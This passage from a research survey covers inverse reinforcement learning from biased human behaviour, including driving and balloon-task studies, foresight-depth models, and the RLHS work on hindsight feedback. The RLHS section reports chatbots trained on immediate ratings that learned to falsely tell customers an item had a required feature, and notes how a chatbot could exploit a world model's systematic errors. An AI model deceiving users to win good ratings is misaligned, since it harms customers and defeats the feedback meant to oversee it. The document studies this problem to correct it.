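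For one cautious driver, the reward that Singh and colleagues inferred depended heavily on what they assumed about risk. Their model gives each concern a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When they assumed that the driver was risk-neutral, they inferred a weight of 0.19 on getting too close and 0.23 on falling behind. When they allowed for risk sensitivity, the weights were 0.07 and 0.64. An AI agent using the risk-neutral result would act as if this driver hardly minded a large gap, and might keep one even when it could predict exactly what the leader would do.

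The risk-sensitive result may still be wrong. It implies that this driver thought the leader very unlikely to brake and was unsure only about how often it would speed up, which is a strange reason to hang back. The predictions can be good even if the explanation is wrong, and neither driving study had an independent measure of what participants wanted.

### Separating the reasons for caution

Three drivers could hang back in the made-up example for different reasons. One minds a collision twice as much as the points suggest, so following closely has an expected cost of 5. Another thinks the leader is twice as likely to slow down, which also gives 5. The third knows the odds but gives a 2.5% chance a weight of 7%, as prospect theory predicts with the typical η of 0.69 for losses. The choices below would tell them apart:

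| Driver | Not told the 2.5% chance; hanging back costs 4 | Told the 2.5% chance; hanging back costs 4 | Told of a 50% chance; hanging back costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral and well informed | follows closely | follows closely | follows closely |
| Minds a collision twice as much | hangs back | hangs back | hangs back |
| Thinks slowing is twice as likely | hangs back | follows closely | follows closely |
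| Overweights small probabilities | hangs back | hangs back | follows closely |

Telling people the odds removes the mistaken belief, if they accept them. Researchers can then distinguish probability weighting from a stronger dislike of the outcome by raising both the known chance, to 50%, and the penalty for hanging back, because a person who overweights a 2.5% chance does not overweight a 50% one.

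Neither comparison was possible in the driving simulators, because participants never learned the probabilities. In any minute of Majumdar and colleagues' game, there was a 47% chance that the leader would not slow down, so participants had few slowdowns to learn from. The study's risk-neutral comparison model assumed the true probabilities, so a risk-neutral driver who misjudged them would have looked risk-averse.

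People may also dislike not knowing the odds. Majumdar and colleagues describe the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single belief about the unknown urn explains this preference for both colours. Their model does not distinguish dislike of unknown odds from aversion to known risks, because both enlarge the set of distributions.

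Kwon and colleagues' survey comes closer to separating the explanations. Most people still stopped when they knew the light would turn red only 5% of the time, so mistaken beliefs can't be the whole reason. But the fines were imaginary, and drivers may refuse to risk running a red light because it is dangerous or illegal. The maze avoids this problem by using points, and its mixture of risk-seeking and risk-averse choices is the best evidence for probability weighting in either pair of studies.

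Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated all of these influences as reward. They asked 23 students to inflate 30 virtual balloons. Each pump earned 10 points, but if a balloon burst, the student lost all the points earned on it. The bursting point was equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 128 pumps, so the best strategy was to stop at 64. The students did not know this range, and they averaged 29 pumps. If that average includes balloons that burst early, it should be compared with about 48, the average for someone who always aims for 64.

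Liu and colleagues then used IRL to fit a reward function with 11 features, including whether the balloon had burst at the same point in recent rounds. This feature had more weight for the more cautious half of the students, and they concluded that these students relied more on past bursts. But a student who wants only points and is still learning the odds will also stop earlier after a burst. The fitted reward function represents that change in belief as a change in what the student wants. An AI agent that knew the true odds and adopted this reward function would still avoid the places where earlier balloons had burst.

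## Inferring how far ahead people look in simulated traffic

A laboratory measure of short-sightedness is of little use to an AI agent if it doesn't apply outside the laboratory or would give a different result a month later. The planning costs that Felso inferred from clicks did not improve predictions of how people said they behave in daily life, and psychologists have had the same problem with many tasks meant to measure impulsivity. Some now use games that look more like everyday life, and interpret the messier behaviour these games produce with IRL.

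### Why researchers left simple tasks

In a delay-discounting task, people choose between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one. In a go/no-go task, they press a key at one signal and hold back at another. Researchers often treat the scores as measures of lasting traits. Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, examined how stable scores were on 23 questionnaires and 37 tasks. When people repeated them, the task scores were much less stable than the questionnaire scores.

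An unreliable measure cannot correlate strongly with any other. The expected observed correlation between two measures is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a task has a reliability of 0.4 and a questionnaire 0.8, even a perfect correlation between the underlying traits will appear as √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.57.

The two kinds of measure may also disagree because impulsivity is several different things. Or they may measure the same thing under different conditions, since a questionnaire covers months of ordinary life and a task covers a few artificial situations. Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) pursued the second idea in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures* by building a more realistic task.

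### Forty-seven drivers

Participants steered a car along a three-lane highway, trying to go as fast as possible without hitting other cars. Every 0.2 seconds they earned 0.2 × (speed/10)² points, so doubling their speed quadrupled their rate of scoring. At the top speed of 120, a driver earned 144 points a second.

A crash deducted 200 points, which she could earn in 1.4 seconds at that speed. But it also ended the round, so she lost whatever she could have scored with her remaining fuel. With 30 seconds of fuel left at a speed of 60, she would lose another 1,080 points. Most of the loss from a crash could therefore lie well in the future, where a short-sighted driver might overlook it.

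The 47 participants, all students aged 18 to 33, also completed a standard impulsivity questionnaire, a delay-discounting task and a go/no-go task. Their average driving score had a correlation of −0.46 with the questionnaire, so more impulsive people tended to score lower. The questionnaire's correlations with the two traditional tasks were 0.01 and 0.07, and its correlations with simple measures of driving were 0.08 for average speed and 0.15 for the number of crashes. Driving scores in the first and second halves of the driving task agreed fairly well (0.72), but that does not show whether they would be stable on another day.

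To find out what drivers wanted from moment to moment, Lee and colleagues used *adversarial IRL*, which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that drives the car. The other, the *discriminator*, estimates whether a given move came from the participant or from the policy:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that the participant made the move, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy makes it, and f is the current estimate of the reward. If the policy accelerates with probability 0.2 and exp(f) is 0.6, D is 0.75. Training raises f for moves that the participant makes more often than the policy does and lowers it for moves she makes less often. The policy then learns to maximize the revised reward, and the cycle repeats until its moves are hard to tell apart from the participant's.

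More impulsive participants had a higher inferred reward for driving at top speed close behind another car. Their inferred reward was also higher between 1.8 and 1.2 seconds before they changed lanes to overtake, with a correlation of 0.46. Lee and colleagues conclude that impulsive people attach high subjective rewards to irrational or risky situations.

The preferences inferred from a driver's behavior depend on how the algorithm assumes she plans. Standard adversarial IRL assumes that she considers the whole future and makes only random errors. If she tailgates because she hasn't thought beyond the next second, the algorithm can only attribute this to random error or to a liking for tailgating.

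A model based on the inferred rewards predicted questionnaire scores with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for a model based on driving performance. The comparison is biased towards the rewards, because Lee and colleagues included only those they had already found to correlate with the questionnaire in the same 47 people. They had tested rewards at 121 combinations of speed and distance and at dozens of moments around overtaking and crashes, so some probably correlated by chance. They leave open whether participants experienced the inferred rewards, and suggest comparing them with brain activity.

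### Several depths and one reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) changed the assumed model of how people plan. They reanalysed the highway data and added a second game, in which 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads. These players earned points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points if a car hit them, depending on the car's colour. They also received a cash bonus of up to about $3.60 based on their score.

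The method, State-Conditional Adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL), replaces the single policy with four. Each policy has a different depth h: 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps in the crossing game, and 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) on the highway. All four optimize the same reward function. The discriminator learns that function by comparing the participant's moves with an equal mixture of the four policies' moves.

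To evaluate a move during training, a policy with depth h adds up the rewards over the next h steps. For everything after that it relies on a *critic*, another network that estimates from past rounds how much reward usually follows from a given state. Leaving aside the lower weights on later steps, the value of a move compared with what the critic expected is

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁ + V(sₕ) − V(s₀)

Here V is the critic's estimate, s₀ is the current state, and sₕ is the state h steps later. Each policy has its own critic.

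Standard adversarial IRL also allows the reward estimate to include a *shaping term*, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function of the state. This term does not change which behaviour is best. But its discounted sum over h steps is γʰΦ(sₕ) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel, so the shared reward would include a value for what lies beyond those steps. Kim and colleagues remove the term so that only the critics include such values.

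Once the reward and the policies are fixed, a further network, the *router*, learns how much weight to give each depth in each state:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) · πʰ(a | s)

The sum runs over the four depths, and training maximizes the probability of the participant's actual moves. The router receives no direct information about foresight. In one training run of the crossing game, the policy with a depth of 2 waited with probability 0.35 when a car was near, and the policy with a depth of 10 with probability 0.23. If those two depths seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing a participant wait would raise the probability of the shorter depth to 60%. Someone who waits for a car to pass may therefore look short-sighted, because her inferred depth shows which policy her moves most resemble.

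### A short window and a low discount factor

As with the two forms of myopia, shortening the window and lowering the discount factor have different effects. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reproduce weights that drop to zero after a fixed number of steps.

On the highway, the difference matters most at moderate speeds. A driver going 60 who sees a car going 30 at the limit of visibility would reach it in 3.5 seconds. A policy with a depth of 12 stops adding up rewards before the collision, while one with a depth of 20 includes it. At 120, the driver would reach the car in 1.2 seconds, so all four policies include the collision.

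But the critic's estimates account for much of the reward beyond the planning window. In the corridor game, a player who plans three steps ahead never considers the 10 points four steps away. An SC-AIRL policy with a depth of three also simulates only three steps, but its critic then estimates the value of the square it has reached. If the critic has learned that this square leads to 10 points, the policy passes up the 3 points and keeps walking, and it takes the 3 points only if the critic undervalues the square.

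Kim and colleagues show that if the critics were exact, a move would have the same expected advantage at every depth. Depth matters because the critics are trained on limited experience and their estimates contain errors. It therefore differs from the horizon in the planning games, beyond which rewards are ignored. It is closer to how far a person works out the consequences before relying on a general impression, which is a plausible account of how people plan. However, some differences between the policies may come from how well each critic happened to learn.

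### Predicting rounds the model had not seen

Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant and held back 8 of 40 street layouts and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios. They then counted how often the move that the model considered most likely was the one the participant made. The table gives the average share of correct predictions:

| Model | Crossing the road | Driving |
|---|---|---|
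| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One policy from SC-AIRL, with a single depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| SC-AIRL with depth weights fixed during each round | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, without a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

In the crossing game, using a single look-ahead depth accounted for more than half of the improvement over standard adversarial IRL. Letting the depth vary from moment to moment accounted for about a third of the improvement there and almost half on the highway.

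On the highway, participants did nothing in 79.4% of the held-out steps, so a model that always predicted no action would match plain imitation and beat SC-AIRL. In the crossing game, the most common move made up only 41% of steps, and every model in the table scored higher than that.

Mixing several policies may also help for reasons unrelated to foresight. In one highway training run, standard adversarial IRL predicted 62.4% of moves. Giving SC-AIRL's four policies equal weight in every state raised this to 68.8%, and the router raised it to 72.0%. Two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on matching the depth to the situation. Kim and colleagues did not test a mixture of full-horizon policies that shared one learned reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the different depths rather than from having four policies.

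The same problem affects the other main measure, which is based on the probability a model assigned to each move. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, standard adversarial IRL assigned participants' actual moves in the crossing game a probability of about one in six million, while SC-AIRL assigned them about one in five. A single overconfident policy scores very badly when a participant makes a move to which it assigned a probability near zero. A mixture avoids this if even one of its policies assigns the move a reasonable probability.

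The policies also played the games. Participants got across in 52% of the held-out rounds. The standard method's policies succeeded about 79% of the time, far more often than participants, and SC-AIRL's succeeded about 60% of the time. Using a single depth of five steps lowered the success rate to 62%, which suggests that limiting foresight made the policies behave more like people even without the router. On the highway, however, SC-AIRL's crash rates were no closer to participants' than the standard method's were.

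### Whether better prediction means a better reward

Plain imitation made the best predictions without learning any reward, so a model can predict people well without representing what they want. When a method does infer a reward, its predictions depend on both that reward and the assumed planner, so their accuracy doesn't test the reward alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a wrong reward can produce perfect predictions if paired with a planner whose errors compensate for it.

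No one knows the participants' true reward in either game, so Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that SC-AIRL and standard adversarial IRL inferred for each person. The average correlation was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. When they trained SC-AIRL twice on the same data, the two rewards correlated at about 0.80 in the crossing game and 0.87 on the highway. Changing the assumed planner therefore altered the reward only slightly more than repeating the training did.

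The better predictions thus seem to have come mainly from the planner. If short foresight had badly distorted the standard method's reward, a method that corrected for it should have found a clearly different reward. The agreement between the two rewards could mean either that there was little distortion or that both methods still share it, since they learned from the same moves with similar networks.

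Two rewards can also have a high average correlation but disagree in important situations. In one training run of the crossing game, they differed most when a player stood off the road with a car very close. If players chose each move with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, moving forward would be 20 percentage points more likely than waiting under the standard reward, but only 5 points more likely under the new one. This difference is what one would expect if players' poor foresight led the standard method to overestimate their taste for danger, but without the true reward, we cannot tell which figure is more accurate.

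Some evidence suggests that the inferred reward is more than a copy of participants' behaviour. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the player was on a road and how close the nearest car was. The inferred reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. This is consistent with participants wanting to reach the other side and waiting only because they had to.

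But in addition to the learned reward, the policies received a reward from the game at the end of some training rounds, including −50 for a crash on the highway. The learned reward therefore does not have to account for all of a participant's caution, and an AI agent that used it alone might do too little to avoid crashes. Kim and colleagues treat the learned reward as a description of one participant in one environment. They do not claim that it is her true reward or use it where the rules of movement differ. An agent that helped people in new situations would need a reward that still applied there.

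Because the crossing game pays a cash bonus, researchers could partly check the inferred reward by comparing it with the points. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, since players might also dislike being hit regardless of the bonus. A cleaner test would use simulated players whose reward and foresight are known. Kim and colleagues simulated players to test the router, but they kept the policies fixed, so they could not test whether the whole method would recover the reward.

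### Depth, anxiety and impulsivity

If the inferred depth reflects how people plan, it might be related to their personalities. Kim and colleagues tested two measures derived from it. One is how much a participant's depth varies, including between states, and the other is how far her average depth shifts when a vehicle is near. They compared these with questionnaires on anxiety and on motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking:

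| Comparison | Correlation | With task score controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in depth and anxiety, crossing | −0.295 (p = 0.033) | −0.225 (p = 0.108) |
| Shift in depth and motor impulsivity, crossing | −0.175 (p = 0.214) | −0.245 (p = 0.080) |
| Shift in depth and motor impulsivity, driving | +0.290 (p = 0.048) | +0.423 (p = 0.003) |

Controlling for task score shows whether the depth measure is related to the trait among people who play equally well. With this control, the link with anxiety weakened and was no longer statistically significant. The link with impulsivity on the highway became stronger. It had probably been partly hidden because drivers with a larger shift tended to score higher, while impulsive drivers tended to score lower. Without the control, the depth measure was less informative than the driving score alone, which had a correlation of −0.46 with the full impulsivity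 questionnaire in the same 47 people.

The correlations with impulsivity have opposite signs in the two games. On average, participants' inferred depth fell near a vehicle in the crossing game and rose near one on the highway. In both games, more impulsive people shifted further in the same direction as everyone else. The results do not support the idea that impulsive people simply look less far ahead when there is danger.

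The result for anxiety also depends on how long the router trains. The correlation was −0.08 when Kim and colleagues stopped training at the point where the router predicted best. It was −0.295 after the 500 steps used in their main analysis and −0.34 after 10,000 steps, when predictions of held-out rounds were considerably worse. They chose 500 steps using a rule that also accounted for how consistent the depth measures were between training runs.

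In a further test, they simulated players who kept the same mix of depths in every state, then fitted the router to the simulated moves. The correlation with anxiety was still −0.24, so it can arise even when players don't change how far ahead they look between situations. The same test gave more support to the highway result, because the correlation with impulsivity almost disappeared when the simulated drivers' depth did not depend on the state.

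However, the highway measure is barely reproducible. Kim and colleagues trained the model three times on the same driving data, and participants' rankings by shift in depth correlated between runs at only 0.17 to 0.28 on average, depending on how long the router trained. Averaging the three runs, as in the table, raises the estimated reliability to 0.50. An AI agent that used a single run to decide which drivers needed help near other cars would choose largely different drivers after retraining.

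Neither study brought participants back on another day to see whether their results were stable, so these games have not yet solved the problem that led researchers away from simpler tasks. To test the depth measure more directly, Kim and colleagues suggest putting the same person under time pressure, which laboratory studies have shown shortens planning, and seeing whether her inferred depth falls.

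## Ratings given before and after the consequences are seen

Players in the driving games found out within seconds whether a move was a mistake, but someone who rates a chatbot's advice may not find out for weeks whether it was bad. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation therefore depends on the rater's forecast of how things will turn out, and that the chatbot can make this forecast too optimistic.

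Developers use such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. If a chatbot gets better ratings by overstating how well a purchase will suit the customer, training will teach it to overstate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Even a perfectly patient customer can believe the overstatement and rate the chatbot too highly, so this mistake differs from the short-sighted preference for an easy day in the work experiment.

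### Two values for the same advice

After a conversation, the customer has a state of mind z, which includes her beliefs about the products. She acts on those beliefs, and what she gets depends on the true state of the world, s. Let EU(s, z) be the average total reward, discounted over time, of someone who acts on z when the world is in state s. Liang and colleagues define two values:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

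hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is the customer's own belief about the world after the conversation, and P is the estimate of a *world model*, a separate system that predicts outcomes from its own information, w. The advice affects what the customer does in both values, but in the foresight value it also affects how well she expects her choice to turn out. The researchers prevent this in the hindsight value by keeping the conversation out of the world model's input.

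A simple utility score measures what a customer really gets. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails to meet her requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. Set A costs $1,860 and set C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. Set B costs $1,010, but its listing gives no resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, so she bought it. If B turns out not to have 8K, the purchase scores −1.

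If the customer fully believed the chatbot, buying B had a foresight value of 1, because she thought it was the cheapest suitable set. Honest advice to buy C would also have had a foresight value of 1. Her immediate rating therefore does not favour the honest chatbot, and it favours the dishonest one if she is pleased to have saved $428. The incentive to lie is stronger when no set is suitable, because honest advice then has a value of 0, while a false claim has a foresight value of 1 and a hindsight value of −1.

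### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues built an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. In each, a customer chose among three options, and a chatbot had access to eight features of each option that the customer could not see.

All ratings during training came from a simulated customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, a language model made by Meta. The customer talked to the chatbot, bought one of the options or left, and said which of two shops had served it better. For the hindsight version, a world model first generated the outcome of the purchase, such as whether the television had the required resolution, and the customer took this into account. The world model was usually the same Llama model. The customer received limited information about the outcome under "partial hindsight" and full information under "oracle hindsight".

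Each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. The researchers used them to train smaller Llama models as chatbots, mainly by two methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the chatbot to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot from the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7b, in the online shop, with partial hindsight:

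| Method | When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by a weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, simulated customers' satisfaction rose and their utility fell. By the end, their average utility was −0.71, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. An average that low is possible only if at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. When training used hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction and utility rose together. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight feedback again improved utility.

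*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from largely the same group, controlled the information that a Llama-3-8b chatbot trained on immediate feedback had about the cheapest item. When the chatbot had no information about whether the item had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the item did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The chatbot's own probability estimates suggested that training had loosened the link between those estimates and its claims more than it had confused the chatbot about the facts.

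### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots with 200 people in the United States. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and paid each $1.10 for about five minutes. Each of the ten shopping scenarios had 20 participants. Half the participants used a Llama-3-8b chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with DPO on partial hindsight.

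Participants each received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of items with hidden features. They could ask about the feature or the price, and got a reply the chatbot had generated in advance. They then bought an item or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

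| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Regret here means returning a purchase, not the value that someone loses by failing to act optimally.

Immediate ratings are a poor guide, as the first row shows. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although the first left them much worse off. The averages and standard deviations for utility imply that about half of the people who used the first chatbot bought something unsuitable, compared with 6% to 15% of those who used the second. With the first chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with utility.

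The differences in utility and later ratings are large, and Liang and colleagues report that they were consistent across scenarios. The p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility, probably overstate the certainty, because the 200 people shared only ten scenarios with prepared replies. The purchases were also imaginary, and this known-reward task relied on instruction rather than payment, so a poor choice had no real consequences for participants. Those who had just learned that an item failed the requirement may have lowered their ratings partly because they thought they were expected to.

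The final version of the paper (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) appeared in a conference publication in July 2026. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong or incomplete

Hindsight feedback depends on a world model that will sometimes be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do limited harm because the chatbot cannot influence them through what it says, and so has no incentive to distort the outcomes. When they used a weaker world model, the chatbot's own underlying model, to simulate the outcomes, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, a difference little larger than the uncertainty in the two figures.

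But a chatbot can exploit an error that it did not cause. Suppose the simulated customer's feedback follows the utility score, and the world model mistakes an unsuitable item for the cheapest suitable one with probability x. Selling that item then appears to be worth x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1, on average. If the errors are random and x is 0.2 for every item, a false claim appears to be worth −0.6 instead of −1, which is still worse than sending the customer away. But if the errors are systematic, and the world model wrongly assumes 90% of the time that an unlisted feature is present, recommending items with unlisted features appears to be worth 0.8, and training will encourage it.

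Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem in support of hindsight, but it addresses a different problem. It assumes a noisy-rational rater who sees the first N steps of what follows. The part she misses can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The theorem shows that a long enough view is nearly as good as a complete one. It gives no limit on the damage if the simulated steps are wrong.

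The outcomes in the experiments were also easy for the world model to predict, since it usually had to predict whether an item had a listed feature. Predicting whether a course will lead to a job is much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations, and that people may value the same outcome differently.

Even an accurate view of the outcome can omit important information. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained on partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model did, so she bought it. Her utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but she could have been entirely satisfied, because the racks were adjustable and she never learned about the cheaper model. Oracle hindsight would have revealed that the cheaper model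 also had adjustable racks. Waiting for real consequences would not solve this problem either, because buyers seldom find out about everything they turned down.

### Language models in place of participants

The training results also depend on how closely the simulated customer resembles a real one. Liang and colleagues checked this by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are a small test, because a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts. Majority votes also hide differences between individuals, which were large in the work experiment.

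Simulated raters are common in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning methods on people other than themselves. In the paper's own study, the eight participants, unlike simulated raters, often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar rewards.

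A language model can stand in for people in a study of bias only if it makes the same mistakes for the same reasons. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested this with 110 people and two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini-1.5 Flash. Each participant or simulated agent chose between options A and B 100 times. They had to learn the payoffs from experience, and saw both options' payoffs after every choice. For people, more points meant a better chance of a £0.50 bonus, so anyone who cared only about the bonus should have chosen the option with the higher average payoff.

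In the first task, A always gave 0 points, while B gave 1 point 90% of the time and took away 10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1. The second task reversed the signs of B's outcomes, so B averaged 0.1. In the last two tasks, B gave more points than A on average. B never gave less than A in the third, but gave less in half the rounds of the fourth.

| Task | Chose B: people | Chose B: models | Chose the last round's better option: people | Chose the last round's better option: models |
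|---|---|---|---|---|
| B risks a rare large loss | 71% | 74–90% | 67% | 81–98% |
| B offers a rare large gain | 28% | 14–49% | 69% | 56–96% |
| B never does worse than A | 91% | 59–96% | 73% | 63–76% |
| B does worse half the time | 65% | 50–61% | 58% | 87–100% |

The ranges cover both models and two ways of presenting the history of choices. In the first two tasks, both people and models usually chose the worse option, as if they gave the rare event little weight. Prospect theory predicts that people who read the odds will instead give rare events too much weight. Judged only by these averages, the models seem to be reasonable substitutes for people.

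The order of the choices shows that people and the models learned differently. After a rare event, the models reacted strongly in the next round, but the event had almost no effect a round later, even when every prompt repeated the full history. People responded to the event least three rounds after it happened, then more strongly again. Unlike any of the models, people also tended to change their choice after any surprise. In the first task, people who had just chosen A switched to B 48% of the time after seeing B gain a point, and 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10.

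This difference would mislead an observer who learned a planner from the models and used it to infer what people want. The planner would predict that players avoid B right after it lost 10 points. When a person switched to B instead, the observer might conclude that she liked the risk or didn't mind the loss.

Both models date from 2024, but newer ones are not clearly better substitutes. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of 360 people. Models trained for mathematical reasoning came close to maximising the average payoff. Among the leading commercial and open models, the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42. The researchers chose gambles on which people depart from the best choice, but these are also the gambles that matter in a study of bias.

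Language models may also be more far-sighted than people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a card game in which some decks pay more at first but less in the long run. All five chose the decks that were better in the long run more often than people did, so an experimenter who used them as participants would underestimate how short-sighted people are.

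Asking a model to predict what people will do does not remove the problem. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *RLHS*, found that models' predictions are closer to how people expect others to behave than to how people actually behave. Telling a model to hold a particular mistaken belief may not work either. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), when simulated students received feedback, they dropped their assigned misconceptions and solved the problem afresh, and more capable models did this more.

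Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer more like people in tasks about preferences, but often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs. Hindsight feedback is meant to correct inflated forecasts, which are errors of belief, so customers simulated by more advanced models might make these errors less often.

The simulated customers in *RLHS* had the opposite fault, if anything. Their ratings of the Llama-2-7b chatbot trained by DPO on immediate feedback averaged 4.9 when converted to a five-point scale, while people gave the corresponding Llama-3-8b chatbot 3.74. The chatbots differ, so the comparison is rough, but real customers may be harder to please with false claims. If so, training on their immediate ratings would reward overstatement less than the simulation suggests. Testing this would require training one chatbot on ratings that real customers give immediately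 and another on ratings they give after using what they bought.

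## Assuming, fitting or learning the model of human error

Hindsight feedback changes the point at which people give their judgement. Another approach leaves the judgement alone and corrects for human error while inferring the reward, which requires a model of that error. To build this model, researchers have assumed a particular bias, fitted a noise level to people's choices, or trained a neural network to imitate a person's whole planning process. They have compared these strategies mostly on simulated people, whose true rewards they could set in advance and compare with the inferred ones.

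### One altered term for each bias

Chan and colleagues built their simulated people from the Bellman equation. A planner can solve it by repeating one update until the values stop changing:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

V(s) is the value of being in state s, which is the highest Q-value available there. Each bias alters one part of the update:

| Part | Alteration | Resulting error |
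|---|---|---|
| max | Replace it with an average that favours better actions | Random mistakes |
| T | Raise each probability to a power n and rescale | Too much or too little faith in one's own control |
| T | Make good outcomes more likely, or less | Optimism or pessimism |
| r | Compress large rewards and weight losses c times as heavily | Loss aversion, as in prospect theory |
| + | Replace the sum with something closer to a maximum | Attention to the best moment only |
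| γ | Discount later rewards more heavily | Myopia |

Besides steep discounting and a short horizon, Chan and colleagues simulate a third form of myopia, which they call hyperbolic. It replaces the discounted sum with (r + V(s′)) / (1 + k · V(s′)). A single reward r that is d steps away is then worth r/(1 + kdr), which equals 1/(1/r + kd). Delaying two rewards by the same number of steps adds the same amount to both denominators in the second form, so the person never reverses her preference between them. She therefore lacks the inconsistency that made Alice turn off for a donut, and we can learn little about people like Alice from the results for this version.

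### What a short-sighted driver can reveal

Suppose the far prize in the corridor game is worth 10 to the player, and an observer wants to find out whether she likes the near prize (worth 3) or dislikes it (worth −3). A perfect planner who does not discount walks to the far prize either way, so the observer can't tell from her choice. A player who looks only three steps ahead takes the near prize if she likes it and leaves it if she doesn't, so an observer who knows her horizon can tell which is true. But the observer learns nothing about the far prize from her choice, so whether short-sightedness helps depends on what the observer wants to know.

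Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function she had. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead sometimes merged, but if they cared enough about speed, they overtook the car in front by going off the road. The observer knew each driver's horizon. The table gives the observer's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward function, and the results of a second method that produced a single estimate of the reward:

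| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of estimate to true reward | Normalised return from planning with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

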